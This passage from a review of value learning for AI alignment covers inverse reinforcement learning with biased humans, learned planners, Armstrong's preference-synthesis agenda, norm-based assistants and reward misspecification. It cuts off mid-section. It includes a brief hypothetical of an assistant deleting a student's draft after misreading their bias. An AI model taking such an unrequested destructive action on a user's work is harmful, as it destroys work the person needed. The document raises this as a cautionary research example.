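| Nearest donut shop | 3 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Café, by the direct route | 6 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| Café, by a longer route that avoids the donuts | 8 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |

Alice takes the direct route to the café, which passes a donut shop. At the shop door, a donut is worth 4 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so she has a donut. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, and foresees that she would give in on the direct route. She takes the longer route because reaching the café that way is worth 1.11 to her, while the direct route, ending in a donut, is worth 1.

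An observer can reason backwards from these choices to preferences. If Alice is naive and k = 1, setting out for the café shows that she values it more than 1.75 times as much as a donut, and giving in to the donut shows that she values the café less than 3 times as much. Beth's detour has another possible explanation. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have hoped to eat there and settled for the café. The model gives each explanation a probability.

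In another case, the same person eats donuts on two trips and takes the long way to the café on another. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because someone who simply liked donuts would have had no reason for the detour. The probability is higher if the model's prior makes very noisy behaviour unlikely.

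Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to people. The 120 participants who knew that the walker usually ate at the café rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. The three leading kinds of explanation (false beliefs, preferences and temptation) were the same for these participants and the model, and temptation ranked below the other two in both cases. It ranked lower in the model because it explains the routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, as in the calculation for Alice.

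Fifty people judged the three trips together, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that most people reason like the model. But it suggests that many of them don't just count choices, since the walker had eaten donuts twice as often.

These experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether either are right. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for a standard other than human judgement. Their model also includes the normative assumption that a person's real preference is the value they would assign without discounting. Someone who thinks the point of lunch is to enjoy it now might disagree.

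### The right bias can still leave several answers

Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits on the step after that are worth 30. With discount parameter k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so they buy the membership. On the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. Only exponential discounting, which uses a fixed discount factor γ, never produces such reversals.

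Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who models this kind of discounting correctly can't generally learn enough about the rewards to identify the best policy. We can see how this happens by adding a second person to their example. Ann has the rewards above, while Bill enjoys buying memberships and gets little from exercise:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
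| Ann | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Bill | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |

Suppose Ann and Bill are both naive and Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Buying a gym membership is worth 1 to each of them, though Bill never plans to exercise and values buying for its own sake. Once they have a membership, exercising is worth −1 to each of them. Both therefore buy 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time. Without discounting, however, exercise is worth 14 to Ann and −0.5 to Bill. A reminder to use the gym would help Ann and annoy Bill, but an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

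It is also unclear what "best" means for Ann, since her plan at home conflicts with her wish at the gym. The plan is better if rewards are not discounted, but choosing not to discount them is a judgement about which of her wishes should count.

Procrastination is also hard to interpret when the costs of working are unknown. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider people whose net benefit from finishing a task varies randomly from day to day. They prove that if the chance of finishing, among those who haven't yet done so, never falls as the deadline approaches, any degree of present bias can explain the data, given a suitable distribution of benefits. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, the observer could learn more from the late paper because the cost of working was fixed and known.

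### Learning how people plan

A list of biases may leave out the one that matters, and assuming the wrong one can lead to harmful mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

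Shah and colleagues tried to learn the person's bias instead of choosing one in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy. They learned the planner by adjusting the network until its policies matched the person's, and inferred the rewards by keeping the network fixed and adjusting the reward function.

The impossibility theorem shows that this can't work if the planner could be anything, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough on its own, because someone who pursues the opposite of their rewards as badly as possible could also do so consistently. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

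- **Known rewards:** the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, and can learn the planner from those.
- **Near-optimality:** the person is close to optimal. The network starts by learning to copy simulated optimal behaviour, and the researchers then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

They tested both versions on 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. They simulated twelve people: an optimal one, five with biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and a noisier version of each. An agent then planned its own route using the inferred rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that the agent earned, averaged over all twelve people, and how accurately each method predicted the optimal person's moves after the walls changed.

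| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner earned about 7 to 10 points more than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But all these methods used a neural network that could only approximate planning, and the approximation substantially reduced the reward they earned. For the optimal person, an exact planning method earned 98.1%, against about 87% for the planner learned from known rewards. The exact method also did better than both learned planners on the five biased people without added noise, even though it ignored their biases.

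Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases, but their full results are more mixed. When they added noise to the optimal person's choices, the exact method's score fell to 8.7%. Its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, well below the averages for both learned planners. An agent could also do well in these mazes by learning only where the best square was, then going there and staying.

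### Predicting well with the wrong values

The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. For all twelve people, learning the planner and rewards together without a near-optimal start predicted behaviour more accurately than any other method, but recovered almost nothing of what they wanted. Nothing forced the numbers in the reward function to represent the person's values, because the network could learn to turn almost any set of numbers into the right moves.

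Steinhardt and Evans warn that this can happen even when the model is only slightly wrong. A large change in the goals a model attributes to someone may barely affect how well it predicts their behaviour, especially if those goals are far in the future, as in their example of 99 days of boring work done for a later goal. A model with the right goal but some wrong details may then predict less accurately than one in which the person likes the work.

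One reply is that a correct understanding of someone's goals should also predict the finer details of their behaviour. For example, someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring, because language researchers once had a similar expectation. They expected models that represented the grammatical structure of sentences to predict the next word better than models that treated sentences as strings of words, but the simpler models did better.

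More varied data would help in some cases. If the person with the boring job can take a shortcut to their goal, they will, which contradicts the model in which they enjoy the work. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or may think he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including many that will never arise. People reject it because of what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge is easy to express as a formal assumption.

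### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. What the observer can infer depends on how the viewer learns.

Suppose the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret per film shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by copying the viewer's latest choice, and will lose at most a fixed amount more than the viewer does. But the observer cannot learn anything else about the viewer's preferences. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally.

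An observer can learn much more if the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule and their estimates of each genre's value approach the truth quickly enough. The observer counts how often the viewer picks each genre, takes the logarithm of each frequency, subtracts the average logarithm and divides by β. With β = 1, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10% gets values of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The viewer's early experiments distort these figures less as the record grows. If the first 30 films were split equally among the genres, thrillers would make up about 57% of the first 300 films but almost 60% of the first 3,000.

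This requires the observer to know β and fix the total of the values in advance, and the viewer's remaining errors to be random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture human limits on reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to estimate every value exactly.

### Testing for a bias by intervening

Other mistakes persist because people misperceive the results of their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options, sees whether each choice succeeds, and favours options in proportion to how likely they seem to be the best. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

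Suppose the user's perception is distorted in a fixed way, so that they perceive a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it seems to succeed with probability:

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Take a diner to whom a good meal seems good with probability u = 0.3 and a bad meal seems good with probability v = 0.8. The diner chooses between a restaurant where 90% of meals are good and one where 10% are. Meals at the better restaurant seem good 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 35% of the time, and meals at the worse one seem good 75% of the time, so the diner will come to favour the worse restaurant. Their choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner for whom 35% of meals at the first restaurant and 75% at the second really are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot distinguish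 the two diners from their choices alone, however many they see, but could do so if they also knew how good the meals were.

They then consider *confirmation bias*, in which users are more likely to explain away an option's failures the more confident they are in it. Such users may never abandon an inferior option. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. To detect the bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

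In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate biased from unbiased users almost completely. When users could switch options, separating them took 27 rounds, but unbiased users faced only about 10 forced failures on average before the test ended.

The impossibility proof concerns fixed distortions, while the successful test of intervention concerns confirmation bias, so together they don't show that intervention can identify a bias that observation can't. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question. For fixed distortions, forced failures help if v is above 0, but not if v = 0, because then biased and unbiased users both perceive every forced failure correctly. The diner with v = 0.8 would still think that 80% of the forced bad meals were good, whereas an unbiased diner would recognise them all as bad. Biechy and colleagues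 show that this makes the two diners distinguishable, but they don't work out how many failures a reliable test would need.

The impossibility theorem also applies to intervention, because it already covers behaviour in rigged situations. The test works because the researchers consider only two kinds of user and specify how each one learns. A real diner who returns after 16 bad meals may be loyal to the owner. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals could affect real choices, and that 16 failures in a row would drive many people away. They also say fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited", and recommend low-stakes tests with people's consent.

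### What could justify the assumptions

Each method recovers something because it takes something else as given:

| Method | What it takes as given | Evidence that could support this |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together | Which biases people have and what form they take; that undiscounted value is what counts | Experiments, but only for the biases |
| Learning the planner | The same planner across tasks; known rewards in some tasks, or near-optimality | Tasks with an agreed goal |
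| Inferring what drivers notice | The drivers' rewards | Tasks with an agreed goal |
| Inferring preferences from a learner | A known β; estimates that approach the truth | Long records of the same person |
| Forcing failures | Two possible kinds of user, and how each one learns | Experiments with consenting users |

Laboratory experiments offer the most direct support, because researchers can pay participants and so know at least part of what they are trying to achieve, but even these results can be hard to interpret. *How Soon is Now*, by Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, reports that experiments on choices about money had long seemed to show a bias towards the present. More recent experiments found little or none after controlling for the inconvenience of collecting payments and allowing for each extra dollar possibly mattering less. The paper suggests that the steps to make early and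 late payments equally convenient might explain many of the recent findings. If researchers can't agree on whether people show this bias with money, they should be cautious about assuming an exact strength for it in a model of how people diet or smoke.

A bias measured in one task may also not carry over to another. Shah and colleagues assume a single planner across tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people probably use different shortcuts in different kinds of task. An observer can learn how far ahead a chess player looks because the player's goal is clear, but this may not reveal much about how the player plans for retirement.

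Large behavioural datasets help with precision more than with interpretation. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most of them contain short records of many people, whereas long-term goals show up in long records of one person. Internet companies hold long records, but mostly of online behaviour. These may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or job the student was working towards. With video, someone also has to decide what counts as an action. If an attacked pilot hits back by reflex, recording this as a choice already involves an assumption about how the pilot's values produced it.

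A model trained on enough human choices might predict what people would do in situations that nobody has recorded. Researchers could use it to test proposed biases with little effort and discard those that predict badly. But even a perfect model would supply only the person's complete policy, which the impossibility theorem already assumes is known. The model would predict that Bob will smoke, but researchers would still have to decide whether he values smoking.

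Steinhardt and Evans mention that prediction would be more useful if we could assume that people's choices show their true values when they have thought hard, taken advice or tried out the options. An observer would then need to predict only those choices. The assumption seems reasonable for someone choosing a career, but less convincing for Bob, who might think about quitting for months and keep smoking because he is sure he would relapse.

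## Using evidence other than behaviour, or aiming at something other than preferences

Someone who wants to help Bob, the long-term smoker, could go beyond observing his choices and ask him what he wants, listen to his reasons or talk to people who know him. The aim is still to find out what Bob values. A more radical proposal is to stop targeting preferences and instead work out what a good assistant ought to do for someone in Bob's position.

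### Statements, reasons and second thoughts

A person's statements can help an observer choose between explanations that predict the same actions, but only if the observer has a model of when people make such statements. Suppose an observer thinks Bob is equally likely to want to quit smoking or to be content smoking, and that 90% of smokers who want to quit tell their doctor so. If 10% of contented smokers also tell their doctor they want to quit, hearing it from Bob raises the chance that he wants to quit from 50% to 90%. If 80% of contented smokers say it to avoid a lecture, the chance rises only to 53%.

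People's explanations of their choices carry more detail than their behaviour alone. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, proposes interviewing people about what they look for when they choose. Someone might look for chances to be honest with friends, or watch the road while driving. Edelman calls these habits attention policies, and counts one as a value if the person sees it as part of living well and not just as a means to something else. An interviewer can test this by asking whether the person would happily let a clone do it for them. Most drivers would let a clone watch the road, but few people would want a clone to be honest with their friends for them.

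Edelman applies this to Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children, and who says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she considered many ways of taking responsibility before choosing the job, Edelman would treat the choice as an expression of her values. If she was desperately looking for any job that would feed the family, the choice mostly reflects her situation. Her employment record would not show this difference. But the distinction relies on Edelman's definition of a value, and plenty of parents would say that a desperate search shows how much they value their children. Edelman concedes that such interviews require more introspection than choices do and are much harder to verify.

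How long someone deliberated may also help an observer infer their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends *resource rationality*, a model in which many apparent mistakes come from a sensible use of limited time and brainpower. An observer who assumes this gives more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a snap decision. Very long reflection may be a less reliable guide, though. Armstrong points out that it may cause people to drift to new values instead of discovering the ones they had.

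Bob's friends may be able to tell that he is in denial. Armstrong would count such judgements as evidence, but if people understand each other largely through empathy, a friend who has never been addicted to anything may misjudge what Bob would want after quitting.

### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong has proposed a way to combine all this evidence into a utility function for one person. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions.

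When people think about what to do, they imagine alternatives and find some of them better. Armstrong treats these comparisons as preferences. This is his main assumption, and he acknowledges that it is normative. He calls a comparison a *partial preference* if the imagined situations differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Two people who behave identically may imagine different things, so the proof that behaviour fits every set of values doesn't apply here.

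The procedure then has four steps:

1. **Find the partial preferences.** Brief hypothetical questions are the most direct method. They have to be brief because a long series of questions can create preferences that the person didn't have before. Other evidence counts to the extent that it reflects what the person imagines, so a statement counts for more when they have no reason to lie.
2. **Weight them** by how strongly the person holds them, with less weight for preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
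3. **Extend and combine them.** The system groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, and adds them up by weight.
4. **Apply meta-preferences**, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of the others. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the process as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level.

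Suppose the cake eater's liking for cake has a weight of 5 and their wish to be healthy has a weight of 4, so the weights favour cake. The cake eater also wishes they were better at keeping resolutions. If this wish raises the weight of health by half, to 6, the weights favour the diet, but if it raises it by a fifth, to 4.8, they still favour cake. Even with both desires correctly identified from the extra evidence, the answer depends on the size of this increase, which somebody has to justify.

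Armstrong accepts that there are many ways to do the synthesis and hopes that most would at least avoid disaster. For instance, the inputs would include a strong preference against everyone being killed, and this would count against any result that led to it. Armstrong put the chance of reaching safe AI this way at 10% or more, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other methods at 95%.

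One reader of the agenda objected to the third step. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and so could not see how machine learning would extend that value to new cases. Armstrong agreed that standard techniques could not yet do this. Armstrong also expects that people will often reject the system's account of what they really prefer, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them, and has no settled answer for what to do then. The rejection could be stubbornness or the best available evidence that the synthesis went wrong.

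### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models have learned from a lot of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's choices. This looks like the information Armstrong hoped a system could use once it knew which sentences describe what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think models trained on such text may approximate concepts like helpfulness and honesty, but would be poor models of people by themselves. The researchers would put this knowledge inside a more structured model that separately represents how a person evaluates the options, weighs those evaluations against each other, and decides.

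Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) give some reason for caution in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In one version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same way, so these choices are no evidence that people like Tenits better. Yet when the models then chose between a lottery and a sure amount, they favoured sure amounts in the currency people had picked.

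Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts from three research reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.07 to 1.96 times as heavily as gains. The larger the estimate in the review, the more loss-averse the models' own choices became, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias. This looks rather like Armstrong's pessimistic scenario for how a system would interpret psychology papers.

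This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, which encourages copying. They were also making their own choices rather than judging what people value, and a model might copy a bias while still being able to identify it as one. Both models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Another problem is that a language model's judgements depend on how someone asks for them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models state with the choices they make in particular situations. In a question about dating, changing the decision-maker from a man to a woman moved the model's choice from physical attractiveness to financial success. The reasons the model gave did not necessarily reflect what had changed its answer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in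 Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that preferences elicited with targeted questions do not consistently explain how models act in strategic settings. Its method estimates a model's preferences and its departures from them together, as Evans and colleagues did for people looking for lunch. An observer who relies on a language model to interpret Bob therefore needs a second model of how the language model's answers relate to the judgements it has learned.

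A more direct test would be to give language models descriptions of people's choices, vary the wording, and ask which choices were mistakes. Researchers could grade the answers only where people already agree on what counts as a mistake.

### Inferring values from other values

We could never observe or ask about everything a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Few people have had the chance to show this preference, but we confidently attribute it even to strangers, such as a cousin of Emmanuel Macron. De Font-Reaulx argues we can do this because people's values support one another. The cousin presumably values their health, which a scorpion threatens.

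On this account, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), with the sum over the outcomes x that o affects

Impact(o, x) = (expected value from x happening or not, if o happens) − (the same, if o does not happen)

The probabilities are the person's own estimates. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The impact of being vaccinated is −10 − (−30) = 20. If the injection itself is worth −5 because it hurts, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her overall.

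Now suppose Miriam learns that she is immune to flu. The impact falls to 0, being vaccinated is worth −5, and she won't want the injection. An observer who had recorded only that she valued vaccination at 15 would still book the appointment. De Font-Reaulx thinks AI researchers have overlooked this structure because a utility function gives the total value of each outcome but not why the person values it. Standard IRL may go wrong similarly by treating vaccination as something Miriam finds rewarding in itself.

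The argument makes extending values to new situations look much more manageable. A powerful AI system that knows people want to be alive and healthy could infer that they don't want the catastrophes it could cause, even though nobody has lived through most of them. This is an advantage over methods that need examples of each outcome.

But the method needs its own rationality model, which assumes that people's values fit together as their beliefs imply. The cake eater may value health, know what cake does to it, and still have no wish to skip the cake. Reasoning backwards is also uncertain, since Miriam may be getting vaccinated only because her employer requires it. The structure helps only when the observer knows how the new outcome affects something the person already values, so it would not help the reader who valued conscious experience but could not tell which systems have it.

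De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. Under Armstrong's agenda, the AI would keep the person's underlying value and discard whatever depends on the mistaken belief. That would resolve this smoker's case, but it may not resolve Bob's, because he might keep smoking even if he knew all the facts.

### Norms for an assistant

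Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant even if an observer could infer them perfectly. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change as people learn, grow older or get used to what is available. Someone in an oppressive or addictive environment may come to prefer what that environment offers. Other preferences come from social norms, a point close to Sen's about commitment. An assistant would have to decide which of these preferences to satisfy, and it couldn't do so from the preferences alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

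For anything broader, they would align a system with the norms appropriate to its role. A good assistant, as they describe it, doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It helps people make informed choices between options they can't rank, without pretending to know which is best. It gives a person's lasting values priority over a passing request, and it refuses to harm others. Such an assistant could tell Bob about an effective treatment and leave the decision to him, without first having to establish whether he values smoking.

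This is the most attractive feature of the proposal, because some decisions no longer depend on an inference that nobody knows how to make. Other decisions still depend on it. For example, a good assistant should probably raise the subject again if Bob is in denial, but drop it if he has made up his mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as a separate task from learning how to help given those preferences.

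They also point out that AI companies already do something like this. When people compare two answers from a language model, the instructions usually ask which is more helpful or less harmful, so the comparisons are evidence about a standard and not about what the annotators want for themselves. The results depend heavily on which question the company asks. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories, but the same users might well say that the chatbot shouldn't do it.

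The main objection is that a system has to learn norms from people, who can be wrong about norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that if most annotators are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by the harm, who also tend to know more about it. More generally, they want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards.

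People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree to, even if they never negotiate. Where a system has little effect on anyone else, each person can use one that follows their own goals. Where it could do serious harm, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on how to rank all possible consequences.

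The last point is persuasive, because people who disagree about what makes a life go well can still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to them. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is more troublesome, because predicting what Bob would agree to requires knowing what matters to him. An observer who can't tell whether he values smoking will also struggle to say whether he would accept a norm that lets an assistant nag smokers.

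### The critique of economic assumptions

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far alignment research depends on ideas from economics. They read 94 papers on value alignment and answered the same questions about each. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values an AI should follow.

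These figures probably overstate the pattern for the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues selected papers that cite at least one of four influential works, all closely tied to training AI systems on human feedback, so one would expect the papers to rely heavily on preferences. They say they chose heavily cited papers to capture the most influential work, and they don't claim that the sample is complete. Their annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thick" (rooted in a social context) or "thin". The finding that 3% of papers gave a thick account is therefore much less reliable.

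Smart and colleagues also argue that the economic framework describes idealised agents rather than real people or cultures. They say that using it commits researchers to treating values as individual, static and reducible to a single scale, and that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested. The claim about self-interest is too strong, because a utility function can include moral commitments and concern for other people, as Hausman's account of preference shows. The objection to a single scale is fairer, since a utility function must rank every pair of options.

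Smart and colleagues would like researchers to learn from anthropology, which studies values in the situations where people act on them. They quote the anthropologist David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. An anthropological description of Sen's dinner guest would mention the host, the company and the manners expected at the table. The household robot needed this kind of information to choose which features to record. However, someone still has to interpret the dinner, and two anthropologists might do so differently. Smart and colleagues do not offer a method for turning such descriptions into something an AI system could use.

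### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (December 2025) argue that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, and give no way to separate them. They are equally critical of writing values down as plain text. If a student brings a take-home exam to an assistant told to "be helpful", the assistant might give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the instruction doesn't settle which is helpful.

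Their alternative is a *thick model of value*, which places limits on what can count as a value or norm without deciding which ones people should hold. They compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. They describe four kinds of limit:

- **Subject or format.** A value might have to be part of living well and not merely a means, which would exclude "acquiring wealth".
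- **Connection to practice.** A norm might have to be one that a community really accepts, and a value might have to come from dealing with a real moral situation.
- **Fitness.** A value might have to remain beneficial from several points of view, as honesty tends to.
- **Improvement.** A new value might have to correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority.

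The best-developed example is *moral graph elicitation*, which Klingefjord and colleagues designed and tested. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the method combined these judgements into a graph to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

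That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject, but it shows that people accepted the procedure, not that the interviews found values they already held. Reflective judgements can vary with how someone asks for them, and here a language model chose the follow-up questions. A participant who began with the Bible and ended with mentors may have uncovered a deeper concern, or may have gone along with a polite interviewer. Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism of values written as text, where it is hard to tell users' own views from AI suggestions they simply accepted.

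They reply that no method of elicitation is neutral. An interviewer could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and choosing a few already relies on a theory of what matters. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the interviewer has to know to ask about a conflict between honesty and kindness. They think it is better to state the theory openly so that other people can challenge it. They also think a standard for improvement lets researchers distinguish a considered change of mind from drift.

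This is a reply to the view that preferences avoid the problem, but it doesn't show that thick models solve it. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation. One useful test would be to interview the same people twice, with different interviewers and differently worded questions. If they arrived at the same values both times, those values would be less likely to have come from the interviewer. If they arrived at different values and then disagreed about which change had made them wiser, the graph would depend on which interview the researchers happened to run.

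## How much error a wrong rationality model causes

Every method for finding out what people value leaves some error in the rationality model, because even an interviewer has to assume something about how people's answers relate to their values. If a nearly right model always gave nearly right values, that error would be tolerable, and better psychology would steadily improve the inferences. But if a small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake in the inferred values, an observer can't tell when the model is good enough. AI researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

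Collecting more data doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong rationality model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates statistical misspecification, where the learning method can't represent the right answer, from behavioural misspecification, where the person doesn't act as the rationality model assumes. Its error bounds assume the maximum-entropy model and cover only the error from limited data and approximation. If the person doesn't follow that model, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's.

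### Mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate study what an observer with unlimited data infers when the assumed model f differs from the process g that produces the behaviour. The observer sees the policy g(R), where R is the person's true reward function, and infers some R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). Skalse and Abate judge R̂ by two standards. The weaker requires R̂ to have the same best policies as R, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order as R does.

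The optimality model fails even the weaker standard if it is wrong in any way. An observer who uses it treats every action the person takes in a given state as optimal. Someone who means to go to the gym every evening, but absent-mindedly drives home once a month, will seem indifferent between going to the gym and going home.

The Boltzmann model does much better. It meets the weaker standard if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and their most likely actions in each state are the best ones. Their choices don't have to follow the model's exponential formula. If someone picks the best of three snacks 40% of the time and the others 35% and 25%, the observer may misjudge how much better that snack is, but will still infer that it is the best.

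Random slips usually leave the best action the most likely one, but a systematic bias can make another action more likely. Suppose a dieter values fruit at 1 and cake at 0, but temptation makes them choose as if cake were worth more. With β = 1 and a temptation of 0.5, they still choose fruit 62% of the time. An observer who ignores temptation will underestimate how much they prefer fruit, but will still correctly offer fruit. With a temptation of 2, they choose cake 73% of the time, and the observer will conclude that cake is better by 1. In a sequence of decisions, a reversal like this in a single state can make the inferred best policy wrong.

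Even confusing two of the standard models can reverse the inferred ranking of two options. Suppose one street has two cafés worth 1 each, another has one café worth 1.5, and α and β are both 1. The maximum-entropy model adds about 0.69 for the choice of two cafés, so a person who follows it takes the two-café street about 55% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that this street has the better café.

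Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only an error in β, and the maximum-entropy model tolerates only an error in α. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards if the person's β never changes. If it does change, an observer who assumes a single β can still find the person's best options, but may misjudge how the person would rank the rest.

According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, these results show that assuming a wrong model "almost always produces incorrect reward functions". That is fair if the observer needs the full ranking of policies, but too strong if the observer needs only the best ones.

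An error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities removes even the weaker guarantee. This result concerned exact matches, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that small errors in either would still give similar best policies. A year later, they proved that this is not guaranteed.

### How far apart are two reward functions?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rationality models that are slightly wrong, which requires a way to measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one. The size of the difference between the two functions doesn't work as a measure. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the difference enormous without changing any decision, while two reward functions with tiny values can differ very little and still rank every policy in opposite orders.

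They use a *STARC metric* (for "standardised reward comparison"), which takes three steps:

1. Of all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, take the one with the smallest length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared rewards.
2. Divide it by its length. Call the result s(R).
3. For two reward functions, take half the straight-line distance between the results:

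d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖ s(R₁) − s(R₂) ‖

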